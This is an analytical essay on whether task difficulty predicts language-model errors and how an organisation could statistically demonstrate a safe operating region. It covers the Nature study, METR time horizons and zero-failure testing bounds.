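### Whether the easiest items were easy

The claim that models fail on easy tasks holds only if the items in the easiest groups really are easy. Zhou and colleagues formed the groups separately for each benchmark, so this has to be checked for each one.

Anagrams start low on the difficulty scale and are the clearest case of failure on items that people expect to be easy, although models have particular trouble with letters. Addition starts slightly higher. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) plots one LLaMA model's addition results on a difficulty axis marked at 22.8, 98.7 and 100. The score for a sum with no carries matches the 22.8 mark.

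The second figure, 98.7, corresponds to a sum with nine carries. The researchers chose each number's length at random from 1 to 100 digits, then removed sums in which both numbers were very long. We estimate that about half of the remaining sums have at least nine carries. An addition of medium difficulty in this set is therefore one that people expect almost everyone to fail, and it is much harder than a medium-difficulty problem in everyday arithmetic.

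City questions are the weakest evidence about easy tasks. All three published examples have difficulty scores above 91, so a model that gets such questions wrong has failed at something people consider hard. Transforms have less of this problem because they include tasks that most office workers would probably call trivial, such as extracting the domain from an email address.

LLaMA models also did badly on easy anagrams, sums and science questions, so the weaknesses of the city benchmark do not undermine the whole finding. But they make it harder to accept a single conclusion about "easy tasks" across all five benchmarks.

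The study's methods also make very low error rates difficult to detect. The researchers limited the length of responses so that about 99% would be long enough to include the answer. The limit could therefore have turned roughly one correct response in a hundred into a failure, and the scoring rules may have introduced a few more errors. These problems are too small to explain why the LLaMA models got wrong or avoided more than 40% of the easiest items, but they could account for some of the failures of a model that appears to fail 1% of the time.

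### Old models, without extended reasoning or tools

Outside researchers most often criticized the age of the models. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four of them. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist, noted that *Nature* had taken more than a year to publish the article. He thought the study's conclusions would probably apply to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used a similar approach to their predecessors, but was less sure about OpenAI's o1.

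Two weeks before publication, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to produce a chain of reasoning before its final answer. This could help with the kinds of problems in the study. Haya Coll tried some of the article's example prompts on an early version, o1-preview, and saw a significant improvement on problems where GPT-4 had failed. The test was informal, and he gave no error rates.

Zhou and colleagues accept that models with sophisticated reasoning techniques might behave differently. Most of the models they tested also had little room to write out their working. On anagrams and basic science questions, these models could write only 72 tokens, or perhaps 50 words, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 could write 1,000 tokens. But more reasoning might not simply lower the error rate at every level of difficulty. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which ranks exam questions by how many students got them wrong,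 found that extra reasoning changed which questions models solved as well as how many.

The study also excluded models that use external tools. A model with a calculator could answer "Add 3913 and 92" by sending it the two numbers and copying the result, so the model's own arithmetic skill would hardly matter. People who use a chatbot with a calculator may therefore see far fewer addition errors.

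Andreas Kaltenbrunner, another researcher who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, objected to the choice of tasks. He argued that anagrams, additions and geographical questions are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use models for them. This criticism is fair, especially of the anagrams, but it applies less to the transforms, which are based on common uses such as formatting data and scheduling. GPT and LLaMA models failed on simple transforms too.

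The follow-up collection by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, which includes the "yummy" anagram, gives dozens of examples from newer models, which they describe as anecdotal. For o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B, they paired a difficult item that the model solved with a simpler one from the same benchmark that it got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a very complicated city question but failed on a simpler one whose answer was Munich, and there are similar pairs for o1-mini on transforms and LLaMA 3.1 405B on addition. On some of the most difficult tasks, the o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

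These examples show that later models, including early reasoning models, sometimes failed on easier items after solving much harder ones. They don't show how often this happened, because the researchers selected pairs that fitted the pattern. The researchers also used the ordinary chat interface for every model except LLaMA, so the same question might have received a different answer on another attempt. Measuring these models' error rates would require running the full benchmarks again, which other researchers can do because Zhou and colleagues released their questions, prompts and grading.

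More recent tests have also found errors on simple problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors, and reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is reliable at multiplication only for numbers up to 42.

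## How well difficulty predicts accuracy in later work

Zhou and colleagues measured the link between difficulty and accuracy on groups of items, but someone using a model usually wants to know whether a single answer will be right. Difficulty predicts that much less well, even when accuracy falls steadily as the groups get harder.

### Predicting one item and predicting a group

Suppose two invented models each answer 1,000 questions, sorted by difficulty into ten groups of 100.

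| | Steep model | Shallow model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from easiest group to hardest | 95%, 85%, 75% and so on down to 5% | 95%, 94%, 93% and so on down to 86% |
| Rank correlation across the 10 groups | −1 | −1 |
| Rank correlation across the 1,000 questions | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.60 |

AUROC is a common score for predictions about single items. It is the chance that the predictor, here difficulty, rates a question the model got right as a more likely success than one it got wrong, when both are picked at random. Ties count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

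The group correlation is so high because of averaging. Whether a model gets a question right depends on how hard the question is, but also on chance and on things a difficulty score leaves out, such as odd phrasing or a fact the model lacks. These other influences mostly cancel out across a group of 100 questions, leaving the effect of difficulty, but they don't cancel out for a single question. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the average of 100 questions varies about a tenth as much as the result on one.

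Difficulty can be useful even if it only weakly predicts errors on single items. A user with time to check only half the answers would cover 75% of the steep model's errors and 63% of the shallow model's by checking the harder half, compared with 50% by checking a random half.

Many later studies instead average across models, calculating how many of a large set succeed at a given task. This gives more information about the individual task than an average over a group of tasks does, but it leaves out the variation between models, so the result tends to look more predictable than one model's next answer.

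### Difficulty as human time

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the time a task takes people as its measure of difficulty. Its original suite has 170 tasks, from single steps on a computer to AI research engineering. The times come from people who know the field but have not seen the task before, as Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) explain in *BRIDGE*. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

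ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *k* × ln(*h* / *t*)

*P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *k* controls how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *P* is 50%, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's original suite gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures come from one curve, so they can be used to calculate its slope, *k*. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so ln 4 = *k* × ln(289/27), and *k* is about 0.58. Halving the task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5.

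That is a slow improvement. The middle column below continues the curve to shorter tasks. The last column instead uses a cumulative normal curve, another standard S-shape, drawn through the same two METR figures. Everything below the 80% row is our extrapolation.

| Success rate | Task length on the logistic curve | Task length on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
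| 80% | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.13 seconds | 3 seconds |

Taken literally, the logistic curve implies that a user who could accept one error in a hundred should give Claude Opus 4.5 only tasks that take a person at most seven seconds. But the curve is weak evidence about very easy tasks, as the last column shows. The two curves nearly agree at 90%, but at 99.9% they differ by a factor of more than 20. We can't determine which is right from data on tasks that take several minutes or hours.

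A logistic curve in the logarithm of task time has to approach 100% success as tasks get shorter. If a model misread 1% of all instructions regardless of length, its success rate could never exceed 99%, but the fitted curve would still rise above that. The curve can also be too pessimistic about short tasks, because only two parameters set its whole shape. A surprising success on a very long task can flatten the curve and lower the predicted success rate on tasks of a few seconds, even though the long task provides no evidence about them.

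METR's results on short tasks are better evidence than the tail of the logistic curve, but they are imprecise. In March 2025, METR reported that the models of the time succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks that took people less than four minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later and stronger model, the curve gives about 92% at four minutes and 99.7% at one second. A success rate of almost 100% on tasks under four minutes is consistent with the curve, but also with considerably higher accuracy than the curve predicts. The suite has 170 tasks of all lengths, so it has too few short ones to distinguish a 1% error rate from 0.1%.

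### How closely human time tracks difficulty for models

A smooth curve could also hide large differences between tasks of the same length. If a model succeeds at half of all five-hour tasks, it might have a 50% chance on each one, or it might always succeed at some and always fail at others. In the second case, the user would need to know more than a task's length to predict whether the model will succeed.

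Liu and colleagues compared how difficult individual tasks are for models with how long they take humans. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of many models, without human data. On METR's tasks, this difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and one extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

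They then used that relationship to predict human times for other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the agreement was much lower, with an *R*² of 0.45, even though 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the real time. Both figures can be right if the real times were fairly close together, because small errors are then large relative to the differences between tasks. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, and tasks are easier to rank when some take thousands of times longer than others. Predicted times may therefore be less useful for ranking tasks within a narrow band, such as those that take a person between one and five minutes.

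Liu and colleagues also plotted the chance of success against estimated human time. Even after they averaged over 15 neighbouring tasks, the curves were uneven, which they attribute to differences between individual tasks. The curves were steeper for METR's tasks and for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, than for machine-learning competitions or professional office work. Task length therefore seems to separate likely successes from likely failures more sharply in software than in those other areas.

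The horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, but the longest 50% horizon in their analysis was roughly two hours, less than half of METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5. A horizon measured on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of how long a task the model can handle in another set.

### Difficulty labels and features of the task

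Timing people is expensive, so many benchmarks use difficulty labels instead. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared labels with results on terminal tasks, in which a model types commands into a computer and reads the output to do jobs such as installing software or repairing a broken service.

| Collection | Who set the difficulty label | Rank correlation with pass rate |
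|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The people who wrote the tasks | −0.46 |
| TMax, SETA and RST | Language models, while generating the tasks | −0.07 to −0.11 |
| TerminalWorld | Not stated | None |

When a language model writes a task, its difficulty label gives the level the model was told to aim for, which may differ from the task's actual difficulty. In the three collections of tasks written by language models, pass rates fell mainly at the hardest level, which contained few tasks.

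The comparison probably favours the human difficulty labels a little. The Terminal-Bench pass rates are averages over 15 entries on a public leaderboard, while those for the machine-written collections come from one or two models each, and averaging over more models removes more noise. But the TerminalWorld results cover eight models, and its labels did not predict them at all. Human judgement therefore seems to help predict which tasks models fail, although a correlation of −0.46 leaves a lot unexplained, and the correlation with a single model's results would probably be weaker.

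Huang and colleagues also have evidence about what the human authors were responding to. They distinguish a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations the task requires, and depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on the output of the last. Renaming a thousand files is a lot of work, but a model can do it with one short script. Finding out why a server won't start may take only a few commands, but the model has to read each result before it can choose the next command.

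A task's depth was the smallest turn limit under which either of two models succeeded. The models were told they had only 1, 2, 3, 5 or more turns, up to 80. Nine of the 11 sampled Terminal-Bench tasks that their authors had rated hard needed at least two turns, compared with 8 of the 28 rated easy or medium. Among tasks with similar amounts of work, deeper ones had lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and −0.31 with TerminalWorld added. The amount of work had no significant relationship with the task authors' ratings after accounting for depth.

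The depth measure could reflect general difficulty. If a model often fails a task, it may fail by bad luck even when it has enough turns, which would make the task look deeper than it is. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that the main model had passed both times without a limit. The correlation for the two human-curated collections strengthened to −0.43.

Depth may explain some of the unevenness in the human-time curves. A person might take an hour either to work through a long list of independent steps or to track down an obscure fault, but a model may finish the list with a single script. Depth doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a model with a new task, because measuring it requires running models on the task many times.

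Longer tasks also lower success, even when no single step is harder. Huang and colleagues built 105 deep tasks, most of them in six parts that a model had to pass in order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the parts it reached, but passed all six parts in only 47% of its runs on six-part tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash passed about 74% of parts and 16% of whole runs. If a model gets 98% of easy sums right and its errors are independent, it would get all ten sums on a sheet right only about 82% of the time. A user who judged the sheet by the difficulty of each sum would overestimate the chance that every answer is correct.

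### Predicting difficulty from a description

Researchers can also train a program to predict difficulty from a task's description. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and web navigation. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 497 AI agents (models combined with software that lets them act). They then tried to predict that difficulty, relative to other tasks in the same benchmark, without running any agents on the task.

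| Information used | Rank correlation, similar tasks in training | Rank correlation, unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Numerical summary of a written reasoning trace | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Language models' uncertainty about that trace | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features together | 0.40 | 0.23 |

For the middle two rows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the task and wrote some reasoning about it. The researchers then had another language model read the reasoning and measured how uncertain that model was about each next token. The predictor never uses an attempt at the task, so it differs from asking the model being tested how confident it is.

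A correlation of 0.40 is modest. If difficulties were roughly normally distributed, it would put about 64 out of 100 pairs of tasks in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing. A correlation of 0.23 would put about 58 in the right order. The 0.23 figure applies to someone starting a new kind of work, who has no earlier results on similar tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer also show that AUROC can make a useless predictor look good. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the predictor still scored 0.715 because they had pooled results from strong and weak agents. A randomly chosen success is more likely to come from a strong agent, and a failure from a weak one, so knowing only the agents is enough to rank many successes above failures. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the score to 0.806, although this predictor did not distinguish between tasks in the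 same benchmark.

Krsteski and Meyer suggest that a task much harder than predicted may be impossible or wrongly scored, while one much easier than predicted may have been in the models' training data. Some of the apparent mismatch between difficulty and error may therefore come from faults in the benchmark.

### Rating several demands separately

A single score may predict poorly because tasks are difficult for different reasons. One scale could give the same score to a long sum, which requires arithmetic, and a puzzle about what one character believes another knows, which requires understanding other people. Several researchers from the 2024 *Nature* study tried to separate such demands in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in 2026.

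The method, called ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding text, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

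GPT-4o did the rating, following written descriptions and examples for each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on. The researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, then tested 15 models on them. The most capable model was OpenAI's o1.

One of their examples shows why separate ratings could help. A model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is likely to fail because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. Averaging each set of numbers would give the model an ability of 2.25 and the question a difficulty of 1.25, which would wrongly suggest that the question was easy for the model.

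The researchers trained a separate program for each model to estimate, from the 19 numbers for a question, the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared these programs with two others that work from the text of the question. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
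|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| An average of numerical codes for the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted accuracy no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but did better on unfamiliar ones. Predicting a model's average accuracy for every question would score 0.5 in every column, because all the predictions would be the same. On new benchmarks, the ratings still ranked about one in four pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order.

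The same predictions were accurate for groups of tasks. The predicted success rate differed from the actual rate by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks. Like good confidence calibration, accuracy across a group doesn't show which answers are wrong.

These results don't establish that 18 scales predict better than one, because the main comparisons are with programs that read the question text and with average accuracy, not with a single human difficulty score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that six of the scales gave comparably good predictions, which suggests considerable overlap. Each AUROC figure describes a single model, so differences between models cannot inflate it as they did in Krsteski and Meyer's example, but differences between subjects can. For example, a predictor's AUROC rises if it correctly rates a chemistry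 question as harder than one about dates. Someone who asks a model only about dates needs to know which of those questions it will get wrong, and may find the predictions less useful than the AUROC figures suggest.

More capable models were not always more predictable. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and other models trained to reason before answering had similarly low AUROCs. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough to make these models fail. If so, including harder questions would raise AUROC, but mainly by adding failures at the difficult end.

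ADeLe's curve also differs from METR's for very easy questions. Its scales start at zero, so the predicted success rate at that point can be well below 100%, as it was for some of the weaker models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this rate as a kind of base reliability, which is how often a model would succeed if the question demanded almost nothing. In principle, this is the number a user with easy tasks most needs, but it is also an extrapolation, because no question in the collection had a demand of zero on every scale. Grading errors would also obscure a very low error rate. When the researchers checked 100 automatic grades by hand, 98 were correct.

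The approach may be more useful for deciding where to try a model than when to trust it. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a less capable system with predictable failures can be easier to use at work than a more accurate one whose failures follow no pattern, because an organisation can plan around predictable failures. Their ideal amounts to perfect difficulty concordance.

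For real jobs, the researchers could not rate every task on the same scales as the test questions, so they asked 410 employees how important each ability was to their work and combined the answers with profiles of six AI systems. An ability can be important to a job even if the job doesn't require a high level of it. The resulting scores are therefore useful for choosing tasks to try, but not enough to establish that a system is capable of doing them.

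## What a safe operating region is and what it takes to demonstrate one

A payroll office that wants to use a model's sums without checking them needs a claim it can test. "The model is reliable at easy arithmetic" is too vague, because it leaves open which sums are easy and how many errors are acceptable. To find out whether easy sums are a safe operating region, the office has to specify four things:

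- A rule for membership that staff can apply before they ask. "Two whole numbers of at most four digits" would work. "Sums the model gets right" would not, because nobody knows which those are until the answers have been checked.
- A distribution of tasks, meaning how often each kind of sum comes up in the office's work.
- A tolerance, such as one undetected error in 10,000 sums.
- A model version, including its settings, standing instructions and tools.

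A membership rule could use human-perceived difficulty, topic, input length or anything else that staff can see in advance.

### Four claims that people run together

Even with all four parts in place, "safe" can mean several things, and one wrong answer affects each of them differently.

| Claim about the region | Effect of one wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The model never gives a wrong answer | Refutes it |
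| The model gives wrong answers, but fewer than the tolerance | Raises the estimated error rate, but does not refute the claim |
| The model answers or abstains, and its wrong answers stay below the tolerance | The same |
| The model gives wrong answers, but a person catches enough of them | None if the person caught it; otherwise raises the estimated rate of missed errors |

Zhou and colleagues move between these claims, writing that models lack easy areas "with no error", that errors are "improbable" in no range of difficulty, and that there are few areas where the errors people miss are "sufficiently low". They don't give a figure for "sufficiently low". The difference between the claims matters for GPT-4's near-perfect answers to easy science questions. A single genuine error on those questions refutes the claim that the model never errs, but someone revising for a school exam might accept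 an error rate of 1%.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) defines a model as reliable on a category of questions if it is always, or nearly always, correct. But a model must score 100% to pass the paper's benchmarks. A model with a 0.5% error rate is nearly always correct, and it would pass a set of 150 questions a little less than half the time.

If the model can abstain, the error rate must be defined over either all questions or only those it answers. Suppose a model declines 900 of 1,000 questions and gets five of the other 100 wrong. Its error rate is 0.5% over all questions but 5% over those it answers, and the second figure is what matters to someone relying on an answer. A model that declines every question makes no errors and so meets any tolerance, which is why a claim that a model meets a tolerance is useful only alongside the share of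 questions answered.

If a person checks the answers, the relevant rate is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the person misses. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and the checker misses one error in ten, 0.2% of all answers are errors that go uncaught.

No sample of answers can prove that a model never errs. The office could test addition on all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, but a model that samples its answers might still get one of those sums wrong the next time.

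### What a clean test shows

Suppose the office draws *n* sums at random from its own work and the model gets them all right. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

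*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

A run of 150 answers without an error therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%. A model that was wrong 2% of the time would produce such a run in about one of every 20 tests. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 correct answers without an error. The cleaned benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues compiled contain between 100 and 274 questions each, so a perfect score gives an upper bound of 3% on the smallest and 1.1% on the largest.

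A test can still demonstrate a low error rate if the model makes an error, but it needs more answers. The upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/*n* with one error and about 6.3/*n* with two. A test that allows for one error therefore needs about 47,000 answers to show a rate below one in 10,000.

The bound is a cautious upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If a payslip takes five steps and the model has completed each step correctly 150 times, adding the five 2% bounds gives an error rate of up to 10% per payslip, although all five steps are very unlikely to be as bad as their bounds allow. If the model instead completed 150 whole payslips without an error, the limit would be 2%.

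One can also ask how long a clean run is likely to continue. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answer this for a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, they derive

P(no failure during a further time *t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance that the program will run for as long again without failing is therefore only 50%. If we count answers instead of hours, 150 clean answers give a 50% chance that the next 150 will all be clean and a 13% chance that the next 1,000 will be. Even after 30,000 clean answers, the chance of at least one error in the next 10,000 is 25%. Someone with good reason to expect a low error rate could be more optimistic, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues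 for stating such reasons openly and including them in the calculation.

All of this assumes the office would notice a wrong answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events when a study reports none. If grading catches only half the wrong answers, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The trials also have to be independent, which rules out inflating *n* by repeating questions. In the *Nature* study, for instance, each model's 47,130 answers on addition come from only 3,142 sums. If a model always fails on certain sums and none of them is in the sample, rephrasing the others won't reveal the problem, so *n* for errors of that kind is 3,142.

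### Repeated attempts at the same task

Repeating a question shows whether a model's success on it is stable. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed, each averaged over the tasks. pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where every customer needs the right result the first time.

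If a model attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With nine successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 100%, because any two attempts include a success, and pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. It is tempting to put the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that this consistently underestimates pass@k. Here it would give 99%.

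The gap between the two measures depends on how the errors are distributed. Both invented models below answer 99% of the same 1,000 questions correctly.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Every question goes wrong 1% of the time | Ten questions always go wrong |
| pass@10 | Almost 100% | 99% |
| pass^10 | 90% | 99% |
| What helps | Asking again and comparing answers | Finding the ten questions and excluding them |

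A safe region is easier to define when errors are concentrated in certain questions than when they are spread out, but only if those questions share a feature that users can recognise beforehand. Without such a feature, no membership rule can exclude them.

Real models fall between these extremes. In Yao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o handled returns and order changes for simulated shop customers. It succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if it had always solved the same 61% of tasks. Its failures were therefore partly concentrated on particular tasks and partly random.

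*SEATauBench* (2026) turns this into a single number by dividing pass^k by the ordinary success rate, which gives about 0.41 here. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a measure that is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They ran each task five times on 15 models and found only modest consistency, even though they set the temperature to zero wherever they could.

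### Repeated use on different tasks

A payroll office mostly gives the model new sums rather than repeats. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent uses as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of failure in each use. The chance of at least one failure grows quickly as *n* increases.

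| Error rate | 100 uses | 1,000 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each sum is a fresh random draw from the office's work, this chance is the same whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated. But if the model always gets one employee's monthly sum wrong, that employee is underpaid every month while everyone else is paid correctly, even though the office's average error rate is low.

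### Errors that someone went looking for

Many published failures on easy tasks come from people who were trying to make a model fail. Someone may try thousands of sums and post the one that came out wrong, or keep only the questions that an earlier model missed. Such an example proves that the error exists, which refutes any claim that the model never errs. But estimating an error rate requires the number of attempts and a sample that reflects ordinary use. The pairs of hard successes and easy failures that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected from o1-preview and other models have this limitation.

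A benchmark built by searching for a model's errors can also make them look much more common than they are. If researchers retest a model on only the 200 questions it got wrong out of a million, its accuracy may be close to zero, although its error rate on the full million was 0.02%.

Searching for failures is still worthwhile because random tests often miss rare errors. If one sum in 100,000 goes wrong, a random test of 30,000 sums has only about a 26% chance of including a failure. A person who knows that models have trouble with long chains of carries can look there first. If they find a failure, they can describe the kind of question that caused it, draw a random sample of that kind and measure the error rate. The office can then exclude those questions from its region, or estimate how often they occur in its own work and count the resulting errors against the tolerance.

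### How a demonstration can stop applying

A measured error rate applies only to the distribution of tasks it was measured on. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the pattern of inputs a program receives in use, and a random test is informative only if its inputs follow that profile. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to calculate the rate in one environment from a rate measured in another.

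For example, suppose a model gets 0.01% of whole-number sums wrong and 1% of sums involving money in different formats. If one request in ten is of the second kind, the overall error rate is about 0.11%. If the office gives the same model to a department where half the requests are of that kind, the rate rises to about 0.5%.

The profile also includes wording. Rabanser and colleagues gave models five paraphrases of each instruction and found that some were still sensitive to the rewording, although most coped well with simulated technical faults. A test that uses one template therefore shows little about how a model performs when staff type requests in their own words. The office could make the template part of the membership rule by having staff enter only the two numbers in a form.

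An update that improves a model's average accuracy can also introduce errors where there were none. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in ordinary software, where a programmer can fix one fault and accidentally create another. They note that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. On that reasoning, an office that needed 30,000 error-free answers from the old model needs another 30,000 from the new one.

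A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next model version. If a development method has produced *n* successes in *n* attempts, and the observer started with no view about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that formula, if three versions in a row met the tolerance, the next would have an 80% chance of meeting it. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. An office that uses a model through an online service needs to know when the version changes, so it should ask for a fixed version or repeat the test regularly.

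### The limits of testing

Testing becomes impractical when the allowed failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, which is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

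Most uses of language models can tolerate a higher failure rate than flight control can. A flight control system may receive ten inputs a second, so the chance of failure on each input must be tiny. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. A payroll office can accept more failures than aviation can, and it can shorten testing further by running many copies of a model at the same time.

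When testing a language model, checking the answers often takes the most time. A calculator can grade 30,000 sums almost instantly, but an expert who needs five minutes to check a summary of a contract would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000, which is more than a year of full-time work. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting the problem after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, which makes doubts about the testing equipment and the grading matter more. They also reject a fixed numerical ceiling on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

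Engineers outside software often avoid such long tests by making the conditions harsher. If a bridge holds 100 tonnes, they don't need to test it with every lighter load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works only when the source of stress is identifiable and the system behaves continuously as stress increases, and that software normally meets neither condition. Software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of inputs. People who infer that a model can do easy tasks because it has done hard ones are reasoning as engineers do about bridges. High difficulty concordance would justify that inference, but the *Nature* study found that the models it tested did not have it, so easy tasks need their own tests.

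Accepting an answer only when two models agree is another shortcut that provides less assurance than it seems to. If each model were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one question in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain why that calculation is too optimistic even for programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too.

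Suppose that 90% of questions are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% for each of two models, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 10%. Each model is then wrong about 1.1% of the time. If difficulty did not matter and the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.012% of questions. If their errors are independent only within each group, both are wrong on about 0.1%, roughly eight times as many, and nearly all of these are hard questions. Asking two models may therefore work better within an easy region, provided that they don't share weaknesses there, which the office would still have to test.

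### How much error is tolerable

Sampling cannot demonstrate an error rate of zero, so requiring one would rule out every model and every human clerk. A more useful standard is whether using the model gives a better outcome than the alternative. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients because human surgeons are known to make mistakes. Similarly, if a clerk gets one entry in 200 wrong and a model gets one in 1,000, rejecting the model for its errors means accepting five times as many.

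A model has to be compared with what it would replace. For 3913 + 92, that is usually a calculator or a spreadsheet, which adds the numbers correctly every time, so a model that matched a careful clerk would still be less accurate than what it replaced. When the model would replace a person, the fair comparison is between the two complete processes, including the checks that follow, because an office's checks may be good at catching its clerks' mistakes but poor at catching a model's.

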